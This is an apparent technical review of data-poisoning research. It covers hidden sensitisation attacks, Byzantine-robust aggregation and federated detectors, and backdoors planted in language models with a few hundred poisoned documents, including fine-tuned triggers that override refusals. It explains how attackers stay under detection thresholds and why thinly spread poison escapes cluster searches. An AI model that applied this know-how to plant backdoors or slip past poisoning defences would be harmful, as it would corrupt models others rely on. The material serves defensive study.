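- Gaussian mixture models and Gaussian discriminant analysis fit bell-shaped clusters to the features and score how likely an image would be under them. They differ in whether each class gets a cluster shape of its own.

These detectors scored images from the accumulative phase as less unusual than images from an ordinary poisoned batch. The paper reports no detection or false-positive rates, so the test doesn't show how many accumulative-phase images a well-tuned detector would miss.

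### How a sensitised model differs from a backdoored one

A sensitised model and a backdoored model both behave normally until they receive specific data, but their attackers optimise different things. A backdoor attacker maximises the loss on inputs that contain the backdoor trigger, so the finished model already gets those inputs wrong. A sensitised model can classify every image in the trigger batch correctly, because the harm comes only from training on them.

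A search for backdoors that tries many inputs and checks the outputs could miss a sensitised model. To detect one, the operator would have to make a trial update on a copy of the model and then test the copy. Freezing the parameters prevents a trigger batch from doing harm while they stay frozen, but it doesn't remove a backdoor.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker recalculates the poison at every step, so it needs access to the current model, which customers of an online service usually can't see. Pang and colleagues' federated attacker also knows the random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. In both simulations, the attacker has clean data similar to the operator's.

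An attacker may be able to compute effective poison using an outdated copy of the model. When Zhu and colleagues used earlier versions of the model they were attacking, the single-step drop in accuracy shrank only from 3.8 points to between 2.8 and 3.5. They ran this test with their own defence in place, so it provides little evidence about undefended models. They also didn't test a substitute model that the attacker had trained independently.

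Controlling the order of the data is a stronger requirement, because the attacker has to know or supply the batch that will follow the ones that leave accuracy intact. An operator could break up this sequence by holding incoming data for a day and shuffling it. Pang and colleagues kept the order fixed, so their results don't show how effective the attack would be after shuffling.

The training method may matter too. Pang and colleagues used plain gradient descent with momentum. Bouaziz and colleagues found that under Adam, a popular method that rescales each parameter's step, poisoned images slowed training but could not make it collapse, though altered gradients still could. The sensitisation experiments also used only small image datasets, with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller, and did not test any deployed system.

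The simulated operator monitors only accuracy. It could also compute the inner product that the attacker is trying to lower, which would take some extra gradient calculations. More simply, it could apply each update to a copy of the model and test the copy before replacing the live model. In the headline run, this would have revealed the fall in accuracy to 28% before any user was affected. Testing a large model after every update would take a lot of computation, but a company that releases a new version every few hours can test each release, as Cursor already does.

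An operator with a saved checkpoint can repair the broken model, although Pang and colleagues describe it as irreparable. Restoring the version from just before the trigger batch would bring accuracy back to 82%, but that version would still be sensitised, and the same batch could break it again. Full recovery requires a checkpoint from before the accumulative phase, at least 1,000 updates earlier in the headline run. An operator who saw nothing unusual may not know how far back to go.

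### Later tests

There are few replications. In the most direct one, Zhu and colleagues ran the attack with slightly altered images on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes).

| Dataset | Accuracy at the start | Before the trigger batch | After the trigger batch | Single-step drop with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 75.7% | 50.4% | 4.6 points |
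| SVHN | 94.6% | 85.4% | 70.4% | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.0% | 42.9% | 32.6% | 6.1 points |

Without clipping, the trigger batch lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by about 25 points, far more than in Pang and colleagues' own image experiments. But accuracy had already fallen by 9 to 16 points during the preparation, after only one to three poisoned batches, and anyone monitoring it would have noticed. The study therefore confirms that one batch can badly damage a prepared model, but it gives less support to the claim that the preparation can stay hidden.

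The single-step drop in accuracy can make a defence look better than it is if the defence merely spreads the damage over more steps. With clipping, the CIFAR-10 model lost only 4.6 points of accuracy in the last update, but about 11 points over the whole attack.

Zhu and colleagues also tried altered gradients in a federated setting. Accuracy fell to 70% within 100 updates without clipping, and to 79% after 500 updates with clipping. The decline was again visible, and they did not report the effect of a trigger batch. Their paper mainly aimed to detect the poison by comparing the current model with an older checkpoint.

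More recent work is related to the attack but does not repeat it. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still lists accumulative poisoning as a direction for future research. The most closely related work on language models is a defence, *Self-Destructive Language Models* (2025), in which Wang, Zhu and Wang prepared models of 3 to 8 billion parameters so that the gradient on harmful examples opposed the gradient on harmless ones. Later training such a model to give harmful answers also damages its general abilities.

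Their prepared version of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, averaged 50.8% on four general benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for the original, and learned harmless new tasks about as well as the original did. After 250 updates on harmful data at the highest learning rate tested, its average fell below 30%. These updates used AdamW, which rescales steps as Adam does, so rescaling does not always prevent a collapse. The experiment shows that a fairly large model can score normally and still be highly sensitive to particular training data. But the model's owner built in this sensitivity with full control of the parameters, and the collapse took many updates instead of one.

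*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) also reports hidden damage, from poisoning one task in a sequence. Accuracy on that task barely changed, but accuracy on earlier and later tasks fell, so an operator who tested only the newest task would have missed the harm. The attack worked only if a significant part of the task's data was poisoned. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) again assumes an attacker who knows the model's current state. It is still unknown whether an attacker without that knowledge could sensitise a large model unnoticed.

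## Why defences without memory fail, and what tracking contributors adds

Drift is easier to produce than sensitisation because the attacker only has to repeat a small push. When many participants train one model together, the server can record who sent which update, which gives the defender an advantage against drift. Much of the theory is about how far that record helps.

In distributed training, as in federated learning, each of n participants, called workers, returns a gradient to the server in every round. An honest worker computes its gradient from a random batch, so the gradient is correct on average but noisy. Its variance, the expected squared distance from the true gradient, is at most σ². A fraction δ of the workers are malicious, or Byzantine, and may send anything. Researchers usually assume that Byzantine workers can see everything the honest workers compute, but that the same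 workers stay malicious throughout.

If the server simply averages the gradients, one malicious worker can move the result anywhere by sending a huge vector. Robust averaging rules prevent this:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean drops the δn largest and δn smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
- Krum selects the one gradient with the smallest total squared distance to its n − δn − 2 nearest neighbours.

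All three are memoryless defences, because they treat each round as if it were the first.

### Perturbations that hide in gradient noise

Robust averaging discards values far from the others, so an attacker can evade it by sending values close to them. In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), malicious workers collude to send gradients shifted slightly from the honest average, within the normal spread of honest gradients. Corrupting fewer than 25% of workers was enough to degrade accuracy by 50% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The same method planted backdoors on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy.

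Suppose a parameter's true gradient is 0.1 and honest workers' reports follow a bell curve around it with standard deviation 1. In a large group, 40% of workers are malicious and all send −0.2. About three quarters of the honest workers are further from the true value than the attackers are, so the attackers look unusually accurate. Honest reports below −0.2 make up 23% of the total and another 40% are exactly −0.2, so the median is −0.2 and the parameter moves the wrong way. A plain average would give −0.02, so the median makes this attack worse, even though it protects against huge vectors.

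Attackers who repeat the shift every round produce time-coupled perturbations. These are small changes to successive updates that push in a coordinated direction, so their combined effect eventually exceeds the noise in honest updates.

### A floor that longer training cannot remove

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every method whose result would stay the same if somebody shuffled the workers' names independently in each round. This includes all memoryless defences. It also includes any server that remembers every past combined update but not who contributed what, so adding momentum at the server does not help.

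The theorem assumes only that honest gradients are correct on average and have variance of at most σ². It also needs enough attackers, with δn ≥ 4(1 + ln t) for a run of t rounds. That is 41 malicious workers for 10,000 rounds and 60 for a million. For any method of this kind, there is then a simple bowl-shaped loss on which

expected loss after t rounds − lowest possible loss ≥ constant × δσ²/μ

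Here μ is the curvature of the bowl, written h in the earlier analysis of clean data. The right side doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so longer training doesn't lower the floor.

The proof compares two situations that look identical to the server. In an example with 1,000 workers, a single parameter x and μ = σ = 1, all workers in the first situation are honest. Each usually reports a gradient of x, but has a 1% chance in any round of reporting x − 10. The average gradient is x − 0.1, so the best value of x is 0.1. In the second situation, honest workers always report x, and the best value is 0. But a fixed group of 60 malicious workers together sends about ten reports of x − 10 each round, and this number varies randomly in the same way as in the first situation.

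Without names, the server receives the same collection of reports in both cases. It must treat the odd reports as either information or poison, and each choice is wrong in one of the cases. The safest compromise, x = 0.05, leaves an excess loss of 0.00125 in both. This loss is tiny, but it is a hundred times larger in a flat direction with μ = 0.01, where the best values are 0 and 10.

A server that records which worker sent each report can soon detect whether everyone is honest. After 100 rounds it has received about 1,000 unusual reports. These come from workers across the whole group if everyone is honest, but from at most 60 workers if some are not.

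The theorem guarantees only that each such method fails on some problem, though that problem can be as simple as a quadratic loss in one variable. The odd reports in the proof are also rare and large, unlike the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues. The argument for memory assumes that the same workers stay malicious throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if different workers can turn malicious in each round, the bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory.

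### Worker momentum

One way to use identities is to average each worker's gradients over time before comparing workers. Each honest worker sends a running average, its momentum, instead of its latest gradient:

m_i(t) = (1 − β)g_i(t) + βm_i(t−1)

With β = 0.9 this averages roughly the last 10 gradients, and with β = 0.99 roughly the last 100. Independent noise largely cancels in the average, but a coordinated bias remains. In the example above, the honest standard deviation would fall from 1 to about 0.23 with β = 0.9, and to 0.07 with β = 0.99. At β = 0.99, a constant shift of 0.3 would be more than four standard deviations from the honest average. The attackers could use a smaller shift to stay hidden, but it would do less harm.

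The server still needs a robust rule for combining the momenta. Karimireddy and colleagues propose centred clipping, which starts from the previous round's result v and limits how far each worker can pull it:

new v = v + (1/n) Σ (m_i − v) · min(1, c/‖m_i − v‖)

No worker can move the result by more than c/n. Centred clipping stores v but does not record what each worker sent, so the lower bound still applies to it when it is used on its own. In a CIFAR-10 test without momentum, the attack of Baruch and colleagues significantly reduced accuracy under centred clipping and the other robust rules.

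With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of order

σ√((1/n + δ)/T)

This goes to zero as T grows, so the floor disappears. With 20 workers, two of them malicious, the formula implies that training needs about three times as many rounds as with no attackers. The proof requires β to approach 1 as the planned run gets longer, so that the memory covers about √T rounds. A fixed β always leaves some noise from honest workers that can hide an attack. The guarantee for centred clipping also covers only δ up to 10% and has constants in the thousands, so it is a better guide to how the error scales than to its size.

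Karimireddy and colleagues went beyond that range in their experiments. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, of which five were malicious in most tests and 11 in one. Momentum generally helped every robust rule. Centred clipping did best in almost all cases, and under two time-coupled attacks it performed nearly as well as training without attackers.

### SafeguardSGD

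Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead remove the attackers, using the running sums described earlier. Their algorithm, SafeguardSGD, restarts each worker's sum at the beginning of a window:

B_i = Σ g_i(k)/n_k

where n_k is the number of workers still trusted in round k. The server then looks for a worker whose sum lies within a distance R of the sums of more than half of all workers, and uses that sum as the median, B_med. It removes any worker with

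‖B_i − B_med‖ > 2R

and averages the gradients of the rest. The threshold R grows with the square root of the window length.

The server makes the same check over a second, longer window. The proof relies on the short window to show that the loss keeps falling where the gradient is large, and on the longer one to show that training also escapes saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. In the experiments, the windows lasted one and six epochs, and a single three-epoch window usually did almost as well.

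To reach a point where the gradient is no longer than ε, SafeguardSGD needs a number of rounds of order

(δ² + 1/n)/ε⁴

leaving out logarithmic factors and the starting loss. Worker momentum has δ in place of δ². With 20 workers and two attackers, SafeguardSGD would need only about 1.2 times as many rounds as training without attackers. But its proof assumes that an honest gradient never strays more than a fixed distance from the true one, whereas the proof for momentum limits only the variance. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the stricter assumption unlikely to hold in practice.

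Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them malicious. Training on the honest gradients alone gave 91.7% accuracy. Krum can't tolerate four attackers out of ten, so the table shows its results with three.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts within the noise | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.4% |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 22.0% | 70.9% |
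| Wrong labels | 92.4% | 31.9% | 83.5% |
| Weakened reversed gradients, designed against SafeguardSGD | 89.3% | 21.4% | 28.7% |

SafeguardSGD removed every attacker that used small shifts or reversed gradients. It removed none of the attackers that used wrong labels, but their gradients did no harm.

The last row is the most informative because it shows an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and stays just under its threshold. SafeguardSGD removed no workers, and accuracy fell by about two points. When the attackers made their attack slightly stronger, SafeguardSGD began to catch some of them and accuracy recovered to 92.1%. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, accuracy was 60% under the attack that stayed below the threshold, compared with 66% to 69% under the simpler attacks. The defence therefore limits the damage from a careful attacker but doesn't eliminate it. The operator also has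 to set the thresholds by running the task beforehand on a worker known to be honest.

### Honest participants with unusual data

Both defences assume that honest workers draw their data from the same source, which is rarely true in federated learning. A hospital that specialises in a rare disease will push the model in its own direction every round, just as an attacker who spreads the poisoning over many rounds would. Averaging over time reduces the random noise in the hospital's updates but not this consistent difference, so a longer record can make the hospital look more suspicious.

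Robust averaging can fail on unusual data even when nobody is malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on an unbalanced version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before. With the median-based rules, accuracy stopped at 75%, the combined share of the two most common digits, because these rules discarded the gradients from the other digits. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this limit. Centred clipping shortens an unusual contribution rather than discarding it, so it is safer than removing the contributor, as SafeguardSGD does, when the suspect may be honest.

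No algorithm of this general type can solve the problem completely. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, let ζ² stand for the average squared difference between an honest worker's true gradient and the honest average. They prove that the excess loss can't fall below the order of

δζ²/μ

even for methods that use the full history. Memory can remove the floor caused by noise within each worker's data, but not the one caused by differences between workers.

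The problem is also serious in online learning. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one honest participant's data favours a parameter value of σ, another's favours −σ, and the best compromise is 0. A malicious third participant always agrees with the first. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, then stays at σ for ever, and the average honest loss is σ² per step instead of the σ²/2 it would be at 0.

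The usual measure in online learning is regret, the total loss beyond that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. In this example, regret grows in direct proportion to time, T. Dong and colleagues prove that a wide class of robust rules can't avoid this growth when losses can change arbitrarily. If honest losses come from a fixed distribution, momentum reduces the growth to the order of √T. Operators usually choose online learning because they expect their data to change, so the √T guarantee may not cover the cases they care about most.

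### Attackers who change identity

A record of past behaviour is less useful if attackers can take over different workers during training. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) shows that worker momentum can then fail, because a worker that has become honest again still sends an average containing its earlier poisoned gradients. By moving from worker to worker, an attacker can bias all the momenta at once. In a run of T rounds, switching workers in about √T of them is enough, which is on the order of 100 rounds in a run of 10,000.

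Their remedy, DynaBRO, replaces the long memory with a short one of random length. In each round the server draws a number J, which is 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, and so on. Each worker computes 2^J gradients at the same parameters. The server then makes robust averages using one gradient per worker (ĝ_0), half of them (ĝ_{J−1}) and all of them (ĝ_J), and updates the model with

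ĝ_0 + 2^J(ĝ_J − ĝ_{J−1})

A large J is rare, and multiplying by 2^J compensates for this. On average the update therefore equals the robust average from a very large batch, in which honest noise is small and attackers can disguise little harm as noise. The average computation per round grows only with the logarithm of T. The server leaves out the correction if J is too large for the length of the run, or if the last two averages are suspiciously far apart.

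Identities then matter only within a round, and attackers can change them freely between rounds. DynaBRO also tolerates changes during a round without converging more slowly, as long as they occur in at most about √T rounds. Beyond that, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of such rounds.

Dorfman and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 17 workers, eight of them malicious, and chose a new malicious group at regular intervals. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the group changed every 100 rounds, but with β = 0.9 it still worked well when the group changed every 20. DynaBRO's accuracy remained stable even when the group changed every five rounds. On CIFAR-10, momentum did slightly better in the mildest of three tests, but DynaBRO was clearly better in the other two, where attackers sometimes outnumbered honest workers. The researchers ran these tests without the check on suspicious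 corrections, so the results do not measure what it contributes.

SafeguardSGD can tolerate some changes too, if the server readmits everyone at the end of each long window. With resets every six epochs, it kept good accuracy under the small-shift attack. Its guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who switches in the middle of a window.

History can also help the attacker. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use past momentum to design an attack that gets round centred clipping.

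### Altered gradients and altered data

Critics object that the attacker in this research is unrealistic, because real participants don't know what all the others are computing and many can tamper only with their data. In the sensitisation experiments, altered gradients did far more damage than slightly altered images, which supports this objection. A defence against arbitrary gradients might therefore sacrifice accuracy or speed to stop attacks that hardly anyone can carry out.

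Farhadkhani and colleagues tested this by comparing the best possible guarantees. They first considered malicious workers who follow the training program correctly but may replace their entire local dataset. No method can guarantee an excess loss below the order of δζ²/μ against such workers. They then proved that worker momentum combined with a trimmed mean reaches the same order even when malicious workers may send any vector, so by this measure altered gradients are no harder to defend against than altered data.

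The match is exact only up to constants, and the speed of convergence matches only when the loss has similar curvature in all directions. The proof also assumes a well-behaved loss, which large neural networks may not have. More importantly, the proof lets workers choose any data, while the attackers in the image experiments could change each pixel only slightly. The theorem is a good reason to use gradient defences when a participant controls its whole dataset, but it doesn't imply that an attacker who can only make small changes to images is as dangerous as one who can send arbitrary updates.

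Farhadkhani and colleagues also considered poison scattered across everybody's data. If a fraction δ of the workers have fully poisoned data and every worker may have b poisoned examples out of m, the best achievable excess loss is of order

δζ²/μ + (b/m)σ²/μ

The second term has the same form as the floor for memoryless defences, with the share of poisoned examples in place of the share of malicious workers. Tracking contributors can't remove this term, because every contributor has some of the poisoned examples. But if workers' data differs greatly, the same amount of poison does more harm when it is concentrated in a few workers.

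### Detectors that check consistency over time

Several federated detectors use each client's past to predict its next update. *FLDetector*, which *FLDetector* (2022) introduced for settings with many malicious clients, estimates how a client's update should respond to the latest change in the model:

predicted g_i(t) = g_i(t−1) + H[θ(t) − θ(t−1)]

The server computes H, an estimate of the second derivatives of the loss, from past updates. A client becomes suspect if its updates keep differing from the predictions over several rounds. This can expose an attacker whose updates change erratically or don't change with the model as real gradients would.

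SafeguardSGD instead checks whether a worker steadily departs from the others, which even a perfectly predictable attacker could do. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) found that older attacks partly cancelled themselves out across rounds, and proposed one that keeps pushing in the same direction. A server that checks only whether clients are consistent with their own past may miss such an attack, so it should also compare clients' accumulated updates with one another.

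*STAR-FL* (2026) extends these detectors. It predicts a client's update from a moving average of its earlier ones, groups clients by how well the predictions fit, and flags the smaller group. In its tests, attackers planted a backdoor by poisoning their data every third round, which made their histories irregular. Flagging the smaller group is reasonable when attackers are a minority, but a few honest clients with unusual data could also end up in that group.

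*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes FedMAST, which compares new updates with a baseline of previously accepted ones, because collusion or differences in honest data can distort the statistics of a single round. The baseline may be frozen or rolling. A rolling baseline could have the same weakness as the traffic monitor in the boiling frog attack. A frozen one avoids this but becomes outdated as honest data changes. FedMAST therefore suspends some of its decisions when the whole group of clients is far from the baseline. That should prevent many false alarms, but a successful slow attack might also have moved the whole group away from the baseline.

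*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a lighter method that needs only the loss each client reports. It flags a client whose loss suddenly departs from its usual trend and gives that client less weight for several rounds. In the experiment, the malicious client's manipulated losses spiked abruptly. A client that reported plausible losses while sending poisoned updates would be much harder to catch, because the server has no independent measurement to compare with the reports.

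Detection also doesn't undo the damage already in the model. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) proposes a similar prediction check over sliding windows and excludes flagged clients from later rounds. It notes that the server would ideally retrain from scratch with only the honest clients. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the longer an attacker goes unnoticed, the more training the server has to repeat.

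All these detectors need enough history for each client. In a service with millions of phones, a phone may take part in only a few rounds, which leaves little to average or predict from. Keeping a separate sum for every participant also takes a lot of storage, since each sum is as large as the model. Worker momentum avoids this storage problem because each worker keeps its own average, but that average becomes outdated if the worker is rarely selected.

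### Contributors without a stable identity

Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which stops one attacker from posing as many. A hospital network can do this, but a company that trains a language model on scraped web text can't, because most of the people who wrote the text don't know they are contributing. The company could treat each website as a participant, but one attacker can register many websites, and some popular sites publish text from thousands of people. If a document appears only once, there is also no past behaviour to compare it with.

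Such a company can still look for changes in the stream as a whole, but it can't build up evidence against a particular author. In the formula of Farhadkhani and colleagues, the company is like a single honest worker with b poisoned examples among m, which leaves a floor of order (b/m)σ²/μ. If one document in 10,000 is poisoned, that floor is a thousand times lower than if 10% were.

The floor measures average loss, however, so a model close to it could still contain a backdoor.

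## How much poison a language model needs over its training

An attacker can choose how many poisoned documents to post on the web, but not how much other text a company collects with them. A bigger training set dilutes the poison, which helps protect a language model if its vulnerability depends on the share of its training data that is poisoned, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned documents. If the number is what matters, collecting more of the web increases the risk, because the company is more likely to pick up the poisoned documents.

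Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. In pre-training, a model learns this from a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant using a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of conversations and human preferences. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

Earlier research defined the amount of poison as a share of the pre-training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1% of the tokens, or a billion in every trillion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues considered such volumes unrealistic for large models and tested a fixed number of poisoned documents instead.

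### 250 documents

The researchers pre-trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. To separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model, they also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

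The poison planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high when a text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough.

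The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data fell more than 20-fold between the smallest and the largest model:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

"Near-constant" is a loose description of this result. The amounts tested jumped from 100 to 250 poisoned documents, so the number needed could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest without changing which runs succeeded. The timing in the 500-document runs is more precise evidence, since the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents at every model size.

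Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed pre-training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through. The share of poisoned samples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and again how often the attack worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen.

The density of poison within a batch had a smaller effect. When poison made up more of each poisoned batch, the model needed more poisoned samples in total. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that concentrating the same amount of poison in fewer batches provides fewer of those updates. If so, poison is more efficient when spread thinly, and searching for suspicious clusters of documents would target the less efficient attack.

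The count also dominated in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They fitted a formula to the success rate with m poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m)

For an 80% success rate, this formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000. Other formulas fit about as well, so there is little reason to trust the exact one, but the raw results also changed little across that range. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

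In the Llama experiment, every dataset contained as many correctly refused harmful requests as poisoned ones, so the extra clean data consisted entirely of harmless instructions. The result therefore shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute the poison, but the experiment didn't test the effect of adding many more refusals.

### When clean data dilutes poison

The earlier analysis of steep and flat directions suggests when the count should matter and when the share should. Suppose a poisoned update arrives once every k steps and moves the model by ηb in some direction. Between poisoned updates, clean training pulls the model back at a rate ηh per step, where h is the curvature. After m poisoned updates the displacement is approximately

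ηb(1 − e^(−mkηh)) / (1 − e^(−kηh))

If the total pull mkηh is small, the displacement is close to mηb, so it depends on the number of poisoned updates but not on k. If the total pull is large but the pull between two poisoned updates is small, the displacement is close to b/(hk), so it depends on the share of updates that contain poison, 1/k, rather than their number.

With 250 poisoned updates, η = 0.01 and b = 1, increasing the clean training between poisoned updates from 400 steps to 8,000 reduces the displacement in a very flat direction (h = 0.00001) by 9%, from 2.49 to 2.27. In a steeper direction (h = 0.01), the same change reduces the displacement 14-fold, from 0.26 to 0.018.

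A trigger phrase that never occurs in ordinary text probably behaves like the flat case, because clean documents do little to change the model's response to it. The formula leaves out the minimum dose that real backdoors seem to need before they work at all. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would offset any weak pull from their additional clean data.

Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and their largest model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Their experiments don't show whether a more complicated behaviour would take more poisoned documents.

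### How general damage grows with the poison rate

A backdoor test measures one response to one trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, instead measured how much poison worsens a model's predictions on clean text. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing either gibberish or text that switched to French, and compared each with a clean model of the same design. Their poison rate ε is a share of training tokens, and was higher than in studies of backdoors. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

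perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model − 1 ≈ Cε^a

The exponent a determines how much an operator gains by filtering. Removing nine tenths of the poison cuts the damage tenfold if a = 1 and a hundredfold if a = 2. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training.

That is odd, because the simplest theory gives exactly 2. As in the earlier curvature example, a steady push b moves the model to b/h. The push is proportional to the poison rate, so write b = εg. The model then settles at x = εg/h, where the clean loss has risen by

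½hx² = ε²g²/(2h)

Halder and colleagues prove the same for any number of parameters. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the clean training loss, G the same matrix for the loss on the evaluation text, and g the gradient on poisoned data at the clean optimum. To first order in ε, the parameters shift by −εH⁻¹g, and the evaluation loss rises by

(ε²/2) gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

There is no term proportional to ε because the evaluation loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small step away from it barely raises the loss. The proof assumes that the losses are smooth enough to expand in whole powers, which makes 2 the lowest possible exponent. It also assumes that the curvature is positive in every direction and that training reaches the optimum.

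The theory can fail for language models because they don't finish learning. Let T be training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates. The model has barely moved in directions whose curvature is much smaller than 1/T, and it starts to move in flatter directions as training continues.

This affects clean and poisoned data differently. The remaining clean error B falls, and if the curvatures extend towards zero without a natural scale it falls as a power of time, T^(−β). The poison's influence I grows as T^γ, because even a weak push moves the model a long way in a flat direction if it has long enough. Leaving out constants, the damage is

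εB(T)I(T) + ½ε²I(T)²

The first term exists because an unfinished model is not at the bottom of its loss. The loss still slopes there, so a small displacement changes it in direct proportion. The second term is the usual quadratic one. They are of similar size when B(T) = εI(T), which happens at

T = ε^(−1/(β+γ))

At that time B and εI both equal ε^(β/(β+γ)). Each term in the damage is a product of two such quantities, so

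a = 2β/(β + γ)

With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the exponent is 4/3, so a tenfold cut in the poison rate reduces the damage by a factor of 10^(4/3), or about 21, instead of 100.

This comparison also changes the length of training, because the balance time is 4.6 times longer at the lower poison rate. Keeping the training time fixed would give a different result. Under the damage formula, a tenfold cut in poison then reduces damage 14-fold when starting from the balance point, and 40-fold when starting from ten times that poison rate. Damage is proportional to ε for very weak poison and to ε² for strong poison, so a fit over a limited range of poison rates could produce an exponent between 1 and 2 even if no single power law held.

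### What the theory proves and what it assumes

Halder and colleagues have full proofs for a much simpler learner, a linear regression in which each example carries information about only one parameter. A few examples are extremely large, with a tail exponent q, and the learner limits their influence with a cut-off. A high cut-off preserves more of the information in rare examples but also gives poison more influence. If the learner uses the best cut-off for each poison rate, the damage follows a power law whose exponent depends on how much data there is:

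- With ample data for every parameter, the exponent is 2 − 2/q.
- With a fixed ratio of parameters to examples, it is q/(q + 2).

For q = 2 these exponents are 1 and 0.5, so a tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage tenfold in the first case but only about threefold in the second. Simulations matched both exponents. The exponents differ because, when data is limited, some parameters have only a few clean examples, so one poisoned example can move them a long way. Reducing the poison rate makes this happen less often but doesn't reduce the harm when it does.

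Extending the theory from this regression to language models requires assumptions. The theory describes a short stretch late in training, with a quadratic loss and a fixed rescaling of each parameter's step. It assumes that the clean error and the poison's influence follow power laws, and that training lasts about as long as the balance time. The researchers tested one assumption by examining the curvature of a model with about 168 million parameters, and the results favoured a power law in the flattest directions. They present the rest as a plausible mechanism, which seems right.

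Their theory also predicts that the exponent a starts near 1 in both small and larger models, then rises in larger models as training continues but falls towards 0 in small ones, where the best parameters for the training data are noticeably wrong for the evaluation data. A single value of a, measured on one model at one time, is therefore a poor basis for setting a filtering target.

### Why the two findings are compatible

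The number of poisoned examples seems to matter for a backdoor, and their share of the training data for general damage, because the two studies test different inputs. Souly and colleagues measured the text that followed the trigger, while Halder and colleagues averaged the loss over clean text that never contained the trigger. A backdoor, like other targeted poisoning, barely changes the average loss on clean text.

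The 250 documents make up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If C were 1 and the damage were proportional to the poison rate, perplexity on clean text would rise by 0.00016%, far too little to distinguish from random variation between training runs. A steeper power law would predict even less. This calculation extends the law well below the rates that Halder and colleagues tested, where they warn that the exponent may change. Still, an operator who watches average loss is unlikely to notice a poisoned share this small.

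Filtering also affects general damage and backdoors differently. Removing 90% of the poison should always reduce general damage, by an amount that depends on a. The same filter would probably prevent a backdoor if it cut 500 poisoned documents to 50, but would not if it cut 5,000 to 500. The operator therefore needs to know how many poisoned documents remain as well as what percentage the filter catches.

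### Early poison, late poison and forgetting

Clean training before the poison arrives seems to offer little protection. Souly and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pre-training, halfway and just before the end, and trained each on a few entirely poisoned batches. At the same learning rate, four batches planted a strong backdoor in all three. Those batches held about 4,100 samples, a much larger dose than the 250 documents, though for a different behaviour.

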